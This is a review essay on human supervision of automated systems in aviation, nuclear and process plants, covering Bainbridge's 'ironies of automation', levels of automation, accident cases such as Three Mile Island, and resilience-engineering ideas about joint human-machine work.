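# Human oversight of automated systems: what human-factors research and resilience engineering have learned since the 1980s

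## Why automated systems kept a human supervisor, and who studied the arrangement

In human oversight, a person monitors an automated system and can correct, stop or override it. Airliners, power stations and chemical plants work this way, and people now propose the same arrangement for artificial intelligence. The person is there mainly to deal with breakdowns and events the designers did not foresee. Since about 1980, researchers have studied how well people do this job. They began in human factors, which studies how people and equipment fit together, and in cognitive systems engineering, which treats people and their machines as one unit. From the early 2000s, some of them continued under the name resilience engineering, a branch of safety science that studies how systems cope with events nobody planned for.

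### Supervisory control

In a power station, for example, a control-room operator chooses how much power to produce, and automatic controllers move the valves and pumps that keep water level and steam pressure near their targets. Each controller repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with the target and corrects the difference without needing the operator's approval. The operator watches the displays, occasionally changes a target, responds to alarms, and works the equipment by hand if a controller fails.

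Engineers call this supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) defined it as setting the initial conditions for a computer, monitoring it, adjusting it intermittently and receiving information from it, while the computer itself runs the control loop. They described it as the third stage of human-factors work. After the Second World War, specialists had worked on dials, knobs and displays, and then on the person and the machine as a single loop, as when a pilot steers by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that designers knew how to build for both but were "neophytes" with computers that a person only oversees, and that government and industry were adopting the technology whether or not the science was ready.

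Designers kept a person partly because machines could not yet do the whole job. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed much of the idea of supervisory control for undersea work in the 1970s. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, but many undersea tasks differ each time, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could manage them alone. As a compromise, his group developed a mechanical arm that an operator could teach short routines. In one example, the arm unscrews a nut, tugs gently after each turn to test whether it has come free, and drops it in a box. The operator starts the routine with one button and can take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

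In aviation the reasons were partly social. In the NASA paper *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) did not think a pilotless airliner technically impossible, but they thought it would be socially and politically unacceptable for the foreseeable future. They also expected captains to keep making command decisions, such as where to divert in bad weather, because of the complexity of the decisions, the cost of software, legal liability and social pressure. The usual engineering argument was that automatic devices are extremely good at moment-to-moment control, but a flexible human should stand by in case they break down. Wiener and Curry remarked that papers making this argument nearly always added that people are poor at monitoring and likely to miss critical signals. They accepted both statements, which together imply that people are kept for their flexibility but given a job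 that depends on monitoring, which they do poorly.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

A designer who keeps a person in the system has to decide which tasks that person gets. The classic method comes from *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951), a report in which the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors listed eleven statements about what people and the machines of the day each did better. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and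 doing many things at once. A designer who applied the list literally would automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator.

Fitts and his colleagues were more careful than many of their readers. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and they noted that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter too. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, collected six decades of objections. Critics had objected that the list is static, although a task can pass back and forth between person and computer during a single shift, that it has no place for tasks that both or neither do well, and that it leaves out fatigue, motivation and the organisation around the operator. Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, three researchers who later became prominent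 in resilience engineering, rejected the whole approach in the early 2000s. They argued that giving a task to a computer changes the remaining work and creates new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than simply removing a human weakness.

De Winter and Dodou defended the list as a scientific theory. They argued that it describes what engineers do, which is to automate a function once the machine outperforms the person, and that such a simple theory will always omit a good deal. This is persuasive as a description, and a 1997 review that they cite found the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique among practitioners. The defence is less useful to a designer who needs guidance, because none of the eleven statements covers sitting for hours in front of a machine that seldom fails, which is the job the method tends to leave for people. De Winter and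 Dodou did credit the rest of the 1951 report with noticing difficulties that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made famous in 1983 as the "ironies of automation".

### Levels of automation

Fitts's list treats each task as belonging either to the person or to the machine. Many systems fall somewhere between, and Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels for them. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and arms that a person controls from a distance. Four of the levels, in the wording that later became standard, show how the scale runs:

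- Level 1: the computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
- Level 5: the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
- Level 10: the computer decides everything and acts on its own, ignoring the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal for oversight because, if the supervisor is distracted, a level 6 machine goes ahead, whereas a level 5 machine does nothing.

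Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale of automation into four, one for each stage of a system's work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An alarm that warns pilots of rising ground automates the first two stages almost completely and leaves the climb to the crew. Parasuraman and colleagues also held that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. They therefore wanted designers to judge a proposed level first by its effects on the operator, including mental workload and loss of skill, and then by matters such as equipment reliability.

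The scale has lasted, and the levels that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles follow the same pattern. Critics object that a single line from manual to automatic implies that more automation always means less human control. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he and his colleagues expected. The scales are useful for describing what a system does, but experiments are needed to find out how well a supervisor will perform at any given level.

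### Three Mile Island and the computerised cockpit

Two developments around 1980 led researchers to study human supervisors in their own right. The first was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps correctly started automatically, but another instrument led the operators to believe that the system held too much water, so they cut the pumps back, and part of the reactor core melted. Safety theories of the time could not explain how trained operators with so many instruments could be so mistaken about the state of their plant.

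The second was the arrival of cheap microprocessors in the cockpit. Airlines had a strong financial reason to want them. Wiener and Curry cited an analysis of one large US carrier in which a 3% saving in fuel would have raised profits by 23%, and automatic flight management could easily save that much. Some devices had also made flying safer. Far fewer aircraft struck terrain after Congress required ground proximity warnings in 1974, although pilots complained about the false alarms. Wiener and Curry thought the question had changed from whether engineers could automate a function to whether they should, and they suspected that cockpit automation might already have gone too far.

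Wiener and Curry supported the suspicion with cases. A twin-engined Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles had a device that senses a loss of engine power on takeoff and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind, so that a hurried crew will not shut down the wrong engine. A broken hose in the sensing mechanism triggered the device on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and the aircraft crashed in the Pacific with loss of life. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972 became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. They flew into the ground on a clear night, with working instruments, after an altitude alert had sounded. A Pan American 707 over the Atlantic lost 30,000 feet after its autopilot disengaged quietly, which Wiener and Curry critically called failing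 "gracefully".

Automatic warnings also caused problems. Wiener and Curry counted them as a form of automation in which the computer monitors the pilot, whereas with an autopilot the pilot monitors the computer. Manufacturers had tended to add an alarm after each serious accident, and by 1980 the Boeing 747 had 455 warnings and caution alerts and the DC-10 had 418. At Denver, the control column of a DC-9 shook just before liftoff, falsely signaling an imminent stall. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings before, but they abandoned the takeoff and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

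These cases are limited evidence. Wiener and Curry chose them as illustrations, summarised them briefly, and had no comparable count of flights on which automation had prevented a disaster. They knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost flying skill, but they did have reports from people who trained pilots. One of these people, a manager, wrote that good first officers showed "inactivity or complacency" when they returned to an older aircraft after eight or nine months on the L-1011. His airline doubled their en-route training time.

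The paper's main legacy was a set of questions that others could test. Wiener and Curry asked whether a person notices a failure sooner when flying by hand or when watching a machine fly, how long a passive monitor takes to become an active controller, how fast manual skills fade, and whether practice preserves them. They also conjectured that operators of very unreliable equipment will expect faults and become good at handling them, while operators of very reliable equipment will rarely need to. Equipment in between may be the most dangerous, because it works often enough for operators to trust it but fails often enough to make that trust misplaced. In *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation*, Boehm-Davis, Curry and Wiener reported on a workshop where NASA and industry drew up research questions on the same subject.

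### Names for the problems

Researchers have since agreed on names for several of the problems in these cases. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divided situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting them into the near future. The Eastern crew failed at the first level because they did not notice that they were losing altitude.

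Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gives no warning, when other available evidence contradicts it. The Denver crew could be an example of automation bias, because their airspeed and nose angle were both normal when the control column shook. But Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real, and the case shows how easily people can use such a label to judge a crew in hindsight. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work.

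### The research fields

Only a small community studied these questions at first. In February 1983, nine experts met for two days in Sarasota, Florida, at the workshop that Sheridan chaired and whose report he edited with Hennessy. Curry came from NASA, and David Woods came from the research centre of Westinghouse, which built reactors. Jens Rasmussen came from the Risø laboratory in Denmark, where he studied how operators in nuclear control rooms reason about their plant.

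In the same year, Hollnagel and Woods published the paper that gave cognitive systems engineering its name. They objected to studying the operator and the computer as separate parts that exchange messages through a screen. Instead, they studied the people and machines together as a "joint cognitive system" and focused on how well the whole performed. Three Mile Island had prompted much of this thinking, and Rasmussen's work shaped it. Researchers in the new field preferred to watch people at work, while many human-factors psychologists ran controlled experiments, and the two groups often interpreted the same accident differently.

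Resilience engineering took its name and programme some twenty years later, in the early 2000s, after several NASA accidents, including the loss of two Mars spacecraft in 1999 and the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Fourteen researchers held its first symposium at Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004, and its founding book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, appeared in 2006. In the opening chapter, *Prologue*, Woods and Hollnagel complained that hindsight had dominated efforts to improve safety, in both research and practice. They wanted to study how people and organisations adapt to surprises before an accident happens.

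Most of the evidence on human supervisors predates resilience engineering, and a large share of it comes from psychologists and engineers who made their careers in human factors, including Endsley and Raja Parasuraman. Resilience engineers sometimes say their field has studied automation since the 1980s. This is true of some of its founders and their colleagues, but they did the earlier work under the names of human factors and cognitive systems engineering.

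## Bainbridge's argument that automation makes the supervisor's job harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) built a full argument around a mismatch that Wiener and Curry had noticed between what people do well and the monitoring job that designers give them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had studied how operators in process plants think, and she published the paper in *Automatica*, a journal for control engineers. By an irony she meant a result directly opposite to the one expected. Engineers automate a plant to depend less on its operators, but she argued that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

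Most of the paper concerns supervisory control in process industries, such as chemicals and power generation, with some examples from aircraft.

### The premises

Bainbridge began with designers, who may consider operators unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system. Designers make mistakes too, and she thought their errors could be a major source of operating problems, although people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Designers who automate everything they can also leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them.

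The supervisor must sometimes take over and control the process by hand. When experienced operators move a process from one output level to another, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly. With inexperienced operators, it swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the feel for how large a correction to make and when to make it, so an experienced operator who has been watching an automatic controller may have become an inexperienced one. If the plant then behaves oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is at fault or the last correction was wrong. Takeovers also usually happen because something has failed, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

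Supervisors need to know how the plant behaves to diagnose a fault, but people have trouble recalling knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge argued that people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations would never learn those skills.

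The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. According to Bainbridge, this consists mostly of predictions and decisions that the operator has already worked out from the readings, and it takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must intervene immediately can't prepare this way and has to act on very little information until there is time to check and think. Much of what Bainbridge described here is now known by Endsley's term, situation awareness.

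Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the basic monitoring, but someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

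Her last premise is that the operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions. A company installs a control computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it works properly. If engineers can specify the decisions fully, the computer makes them faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria, so no one can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge more generally whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the company chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate for those decisions, since the operator then has no good basis for accepting or rejecting them.

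She also thought the arrangement was bad for morale. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. A supervisor's job can be both very boring and very responsible, and it offers no chance to gain or keep the skills that the responsibility requires.

### Remedies and their limits

Together, these premises imply that automation leaves the supervisor with a job that only someone already controlling the plant could do. Bainbridge considered several ways to reduce the problem.

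Operators who must notice a rare event quickly need alarms, and possibly alarms on the alarms. A large plant also needs a way to analyse them, because a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. For example, operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion and fires of 24 July 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also reports that the control-room graphics gave no overview of the process and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

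Alarms may also come too late, because an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe is slowly blocking, for instance, the controller may keep the flow on target by opening a valve wider, until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge therefore wanted the automation to monitor for such unusual movements and to fail obviously. She argued that designers should not copy the human quality of failing gracefully in computers, and cited Wiener and Curry's criticism of equipment that fails this way.

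If operators must check individual decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Bainbridge also cited a 1980 report by A. R. Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

The right response to a failure depends partly on how much time there is to act. Bainbridge wanted shutdown to be automatic where it is simple and cheap. But some processes are too complex or costly to stop, and an aircraft has to keep flying. A person can manage a shutdown if the process tolerates a delay of several minutes while they work out what is happening. When there is less time, operators can save some by using responses they have practised until they no longer need to think. They need frequent sessions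 on a realistic simulator to learn these responses, and trainers who understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If the response requires more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine should do some of them.

Some failures develop within seconds and without warning, so even an up-to-date picture of the plant would not help the operator. Bainbridge's example was a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. She concluded that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and that nobody should build it if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Barry Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, interpreted this as advice to drill operators until their reactions are automatic, in a 2017 review also titled *Ironies of Automation*. He seems to be mistaken,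 because Bainbridge discusses drilled human responses separately, as a remedy for slower failures. The nuclear industry has a similar rule in an American standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which sets requirements for deciding whether an operator may start or adjust a safety system or whether the plant needs automatic protection or a redesign.

To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A company that rejects this idea has to provide simulator practice instead. A simple simulator can teach how the process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies. Written procedures are incomplete for the same reason,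 and companies expect operators to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

### A time budget for taking over

An operator can take over successfully only if there is enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act before harm occurs. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), which covers work that operators do by hand after a fire, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the available time, and reliable only if different crews can do so dependably under varying conditions. One success in three attempts shows that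 an action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

The following example uses invented numbers. A chemical reactor's cooling system begins to fail, and the vessel will be damaged 18 minutes later unless someone restores cooling. All times are in minutes from the start of the fault.

| | Operator controlling by hand | Supervisor of automation | Supervisor with an earlier alarm | Supervisor with an earlier alarm and a practised response |
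|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Practised response | – | – | – | 1 |
| Understand | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Act | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Time needed** | **8** | **20** | **17** | **18** |
| **Time available** | **18** | **18** | **18** | **28** |
| **Time to spare** | **10** | **–2** | **1** | **10** |

The operator controlling by hand notices the cooling weaken almost at once. The supervisor notices only after five minutes, because the automatic controller has been compensating. Understanding the fault takes another nine minutes, still less than the quarter of an hour that Bainbridge's manual operators allowed themselves to get a feel for the plant. The repair also takes longer, because the supervisor is out of practice and overcorrects. Each delay is modest, but together they make the takeover two minutes too late.

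An alarm on unusual valve movements saves three minutes. This makes the action feasible but hardly reliable, because there is only one minute to spare. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants extra time for problems such as a stiff handwheel, a locked door, an initial mistake or a slower crew. In the last column, the supervisor immediately opens an emergency cooling line, as practised. This takes one minute and delays the damage by ten minutes, which leaves a reasonable margin. But if the vessel overheated in ten seconds, none of these measures would be enough, and the plant would need automatic protection.

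Operators can misdiagnose a problem even when they have plenty of time. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms sounded almost immediately in a control room in Edmonton, Canada. Strauch recounts that the operators thought the alarms came from a break in the flow of oil inside an intact pipe, and they followed the procedure for that. They ran the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, which forced more oil out of the rupture. They called in supervisors, who agreed with the diagnosis. The mistake lasted more than 17 hours, until an employee at the site told them what had happened. A practised response can fail for the same reason, since it helps only if the crew is facing the problem it was designed for.

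### Which steps are evidence and which are logic

Some of Bainbridge's premises follow from how designers divide the work, so they apply to any kind of plant and don't depend on the technology of 1983. Designers who automate whatever they can leave the operator with the tasks they can't automate. They can avoid this by choosing the operator's tasks deliberately. If a person takes over only when the automation cannot cope, takeovers will happen in abnormal conditions. Designers can reduce this problem by involving the operator before conditions deteriorate.

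The argument about checking is also mainly logical, but it is less general than the phrase "impossible task" suggests. A supervisor who cannot reproduce a computer's calculation may still be able to see that the reactor is getting too hot. Checking results works if the supervisor can see them, knows what they should be, and has time to correct a bad one before it causes harm. Bainbridge's conclusion therefore applies most strongly where bad decisions cause harm quickly or do not show until later. She thought that computers designed to catch human errors should similarly check the effects of an operator's actions in most cases, because this makes no assumption about the operator's strategy.

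The claims about skill, memory and attention are empirical, and the paper's support for them is uneven. The studies of experienced and inexperienced operators compared different people rather than following the same operators before and after automation, so they show that practice helps but not how fast a skill fades. The early arrival of manual operators shows that they valued the preparation, but not how much worse they would have done without it. Bainbridge claims that effective monitoring becomes impossible after half an hour, while Strauch says more cautiously that its quality declines. The difference matters because a supervisor whose attention has declined will still catch some faults. Later laboratory experiments measured the decline in vigilance and the complacency that reliable equipment encourages.

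Bainbridge reported results that complicate her argument. In one pair of experiments from 1981, people with a single control task performed better by hand, but people in a busy cockpit simulator performed better with an autopilot. In another study, pilots planned further ahead during an aircraft emergency if the autopilot was flying, presumably because they had time to think. Automation can therefore make a supervisor's job easier when the workload is high and the automatic system is still working.

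Evidence from realistic settings is also in dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested a later model with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The model predicts that more automation improves routine performance but makes failures harder to handle. They did not find this trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not properly tested the prediction. The model is narrower than Bainbridge's argument, so neither side's case settles whether she was right.

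Other parts of the paper are specific to the process plants of the early 1980s. Many supervisors had once run their plants by hand, and Bainbridge could assume a trained crew in a control room. Her advice to keep the main readings on directly wired instruments, in case the computer screens failed, reflects the equipment of the time. She also assumed that a control computer follows rules that engineers have written out, which is not true of an AI component. Many of her remedies depend on a plant that can wait several minutes or shut down safely. Her method for working out what a supervisor will need is sound, but the times and remedies have to be worked out for each system.

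In a criticism from resilience engineering, *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) points out that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task without affecting anything else. She came close when she wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts, and when she objected that the Fitts list ignores how people and computers work together. Hollnagel and Dekker go further than she did on procedures, arguing that in unusual situations it can be safer to depart from the rules than to follow them.

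### What Strauch found unresolved

Strauch compared Bainbridge's argument with accidents from the following three decades, several of which he had helped investigate. In one, the captain of the cruise ship *Crown Princess* and his deputy gave the automatic navigation system the wrong sea state, and the ship began to wander. They then raised the limit on how sharply the system could steer, partly to silence alarms, and left the bridge to the second mate. When the turns grew worse, the mate took manual control, as his training would have suggested, but his corrections made them larger still. The ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

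Strauch saw this as almost exactly the swinging that Bainbridge had predicted. It does resemble her prediction, but Strauch's account does not show that the mate's steering skill had faded. The mate did not know what settings his superiors had chosen, so the case better supports Bainbridge's point about lacking a current picture of the system.

Three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, made Strauch doubt that experience alone would solve the problem. In each, the pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed during the approach and did not notice that the speed had become dangerously high or low. Airlines and regulators read accident reports closely, and pilots rarely repeat an error so exactly.

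Strauch also found that companies had not fully adopted Bainbridge's remedies. The airline in the 2013 accident told pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional flying by hand. The pipeline operators had practised on simulators, but the sessions had become routine and did not prepare them for the rupture. Strauch attributed much of this to cost, since training brings in no revenue and few companies provide more than regulators require. Meanwhile, designers kept adding functions. A 2013 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots often taught themselves to use the automation on regular flights, unsupervised, so a person could qualify to operate a system without fully understanding it.

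Accidents chosen because they fit an argument cannot show how often the problem occurs. Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, acknowledged this about their own review, which also relied on published cases and found that the ironies persisted. Strauch noted that accidents had become rarer in aviation, chemical refining and nuclear power. In 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year, whereas he knew of no fatal commercial jet accident there since 2013. He credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, including automatic warnings of terrain and other aircraft. This improvement is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, because automation can prevent so many failures that a system becomes safer overall while the remaining failures become harder for a person to handle. But the improved safety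 record does count against using her paper to argue for less automation.

Strauch did not expect anyone to resolve the ironies soon. Nobody can guarantee that a complex system is free of faults, so he thought regulators and the public would keep demanding a human operator, whose job would have the same difficulties. He wrote that researchers still had to develop procedures that let operators benefit from automation while staying alert and keeping their skills, and displays that help operators find the cause when several alarms sound at once.

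## How resilience engineering explains the human contribution to safety

Bainbridge asked how well a person can serve as a machine's backup. Cognitive systems engineers, and later resilience engineers, asked how well people and machines perform together, in ordinary work as well as in emergencies. They concluded that people keep complex systems running by constantly adjusting to conditions the designers did not foresee. If they are right, a designer who thinks of the operator only as a backup overlooks most of what the operator does.

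### The joint cognitive system

The idea of a joint cognitive system comes from the 1983 founding paper of cognitive systems engineering, reprinted as *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999). Hollnagel and Woods were interested in how work gets planned and decided, whereas traditional studies of people and machines had dealt mainly with physical and physiological matters, such as whether an operator can reach a lever or read a dial. They defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals, uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions, and can view a problem in more than one way. A person meets this definition alone, and a crew and its autopilot can meet it together as a joint cognitive system.

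The choice of what to analyze as a unit affects what an investigator looks for. In the 1972 crash near Miami, the pilots were qualified and the aircraft could fly, but nobody was controlling the altitude after the autopilot disengaged. An investigator who examined the crew and the equipment separately might find little wrong with either and miss the failure in how they worked together. The joint cognitive system is a choice about what to include in the analysis, so no experiment can prove it right or wrong. It is useful if it helps designers notice problems they would otherwise miss.

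### Why dividing up the tasks is not enough

Designers who use the Fitts list compare people with machines task by task. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that this method cannot improve coordination between them. (The acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) The method treats automation as a quantitative change, with fewer tasks for the person and more for the machine. They thought the important effects were qualitative, because people have to change their skills and routines to work with the new equipment.

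The substitution principle is the mistaken assumption that a computer can simply take over a person's work, and Hollnagel and Dekker trace it to the idea of interchangeable parts. A person and a computer affect each other, so they cannot simply be swapped the way a mechanic swaps bolts, which wear slowly and do not interact.

Hollnagel and Dekker illustrate this with a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of a new computerised monitor for heart surgery. The anaesthetic team needed to follow rapid changes in blood pressure while the patient was on a heart-lung machine, but the monitor did not readily show them. So before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and displayed that window. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although someone had to set it up each time. A task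 list would include the machine's function of displaying blood pressure but not the new job of preparing the display.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, made a similar objection to levels of automation. They distinguished a machine's ability to manage without help from its freedom to act without permission. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more for themselves than the agency allowed. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. Designers can also do the opposite and give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A single scale from manual to automatic cannot describe both situations.

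Bradshaw and colleagues cited a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advised the Department of Defense to stop debating levels of autonomy. It reasoned that a mission contains many functions, often running at once, and that the division of work between people and computers can differ for each one. The task force also said that readers often misinterpreted Sheridan's scale, so part of the criticism concerns how people used the levels. The four separate scales of Parasuraman and colleagues already address some of the criticism.

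Dekker and Woods proposed a different question about people and machines: "How do we make them get along together?" This is a better guide to what can go wrong than asking how to divide tasks between them, but someone still has to decide what the machine will do.

### What makes a machine a "team player"

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties that designers need to build in from the beginning. The first, observability, means that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process. The second, directability, means that users can easily redirect the machine when they see a need to intervene. An off switch alone provides very little directability, because the operator who uses it loses all the machine's help at once.

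Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player" in joint human-agent activity*, based a longer list on how people coordinate with one another. They identified four requirements for joint activity:

- **A basic compact:** an agreement, often unspoken, to work towards shared goals and to tell the others before dropping out.
- **Mutual predictability:** each member can anticipate the others well enough to plan.
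- **Mutual directability:** members can change what the others are doing as conditions and priorities change.
- **Common ground:** the knowledge and assumptions that members share, which they have to keep repairing.

Common ground takes effort even among people. At an army exercise, Klein and colleagues watched a critical event appear on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he called to check.

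The ten challenges apply these requirements to software. A machine on the team should keep to the compact, model what its partners are trying to do, behave predictably and accept direction. It should also reveal its status and intentions, interpret its partners' signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help direct attention and keep the effort of coordination down. Some of these aims conflict. For example, a machine that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder to predict, and a machine that reports everything takes up the operator's time.

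Klein and colleagues used ice on an aircraft's wings to show why automation should make its status clear. Ice that builds up unevenly gives one wing more lift than the other, and the autopilot corrects for this without alerting the crew. The flight seems normal until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over late and unprepared, and the aircraft may lurch. Bainbridge described the same problem, in which a controller's corrections hide a fault. An alarm at a fixed threshold is only a partial solution. Klein and colleagues warned that it will usually sound too early, so that it becomes a nuisance, or too late to be useful. They wanted the machine to indicate that it was having trouble while it could still compensate. Woods calls equipment without such signals "strong silent" automation.

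They suggested that operators could direct a machine through policies, which are explicit limits on its behaviour that people can change while it is running, without rewriting its code. But they did not believe that any automation available or foreseeable in 2004 could fully enter into a basic compact. At best, they imagined a future machine joining a team as a young child or a novice does, taking instructions literally and anticipating poorly. They based their requirements on an analogy with human teams, supported by aviation cases, so the requirements are design goals that others would have to test.

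### Work as planned and work as done

Resilience engineers distinguish work as planned, or "work-as-imagined", from work as done. The plan includes procedures, design and the assumptions that managers and designers make about other people's jobs. People do the actual work with missing equipment, unusual patients, late deliveries and conflicting instructions. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that the two will always differ, because conditions keep changing and nobody can foresee them all.

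People close the gap between the plan and reality by varying what they do, as the anaesthetic team did in its preparations. Hollnagel and Dekker call this variability "putty". If the hospital had forbidden any departure from the manufacturer's standard display, staff would have monitored the patient less well.

Hollnagel and Dekker accuse human factors of treating this variability mainly as a defect. They trace the attitude to Fitts, who referred to the "relative fallibility of a man to a machine", and argue that the field still thinks of people as unreliable parts. In their account it has tried to correct the parts through training, procedures, design and automation, and each remedy has its own irony:

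- **Training** may aim to teach people exactly what the job requires and nothing more. Hollnagel and Dekker compare this to Procrustes, the robber of Greek legend who cut or stretched his guests to fit a bed. An operator with no surplus skill has nothing to draw on when the job changes, as the Boeing 737 MAX crews found.
- **Procedures** depend on the writers' having imagined the situation correctly.
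- **Design** also starts from imagined work, so a new device can create more gaps for people to fill.
- **Automation** accepts only the inputs its designers defined. If a user does something else, the machine may ignore it or go into a state nobody expected, so the designer has to treat the user as a machine with a fixed set of responses.

The result is what Hollnagel and Dekker call the "worker-as-imagined", who mostly follows the rules but becomes creative when necessary. They recommend that designers ask workers why they do things the way they do and what obstacles the organisation puts in front of them. They also suggest asking workers to name the most foolish step the organisation makes them take to get the equipment working.

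Hollnagel and Dekker's criticism fits a designer who writes a procedure and blames anyone who departs from it, but it is less fair to human factors as a whole. Fitts and his colleagues worried about maintaining skills, and Bainbridge wrote that companies rely on operators' intelligence to fill gaps in procedures. Hollnagel and Dekker do want to keep variability within acceptable limits, by understanding its causes rather than enforcing compliance. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which variations are acceptable, and the same improvisation can save one patient and harm another.

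### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

A brittle system performs well until events exceed what its builders prepared it for, then suddenly fails. In *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview with the software magazine Increment, Woods contrasted brittleness with three properties that people often confuse. Reliability is a record of past performance, and it predicts the future only if conditions stay the same, so a highly reliable system can still be brittle. Robustness is the ability to withstand threats that designers already understand. Extensibility is the ability to stretch when an event falls outside the plans, including the contingency plans.

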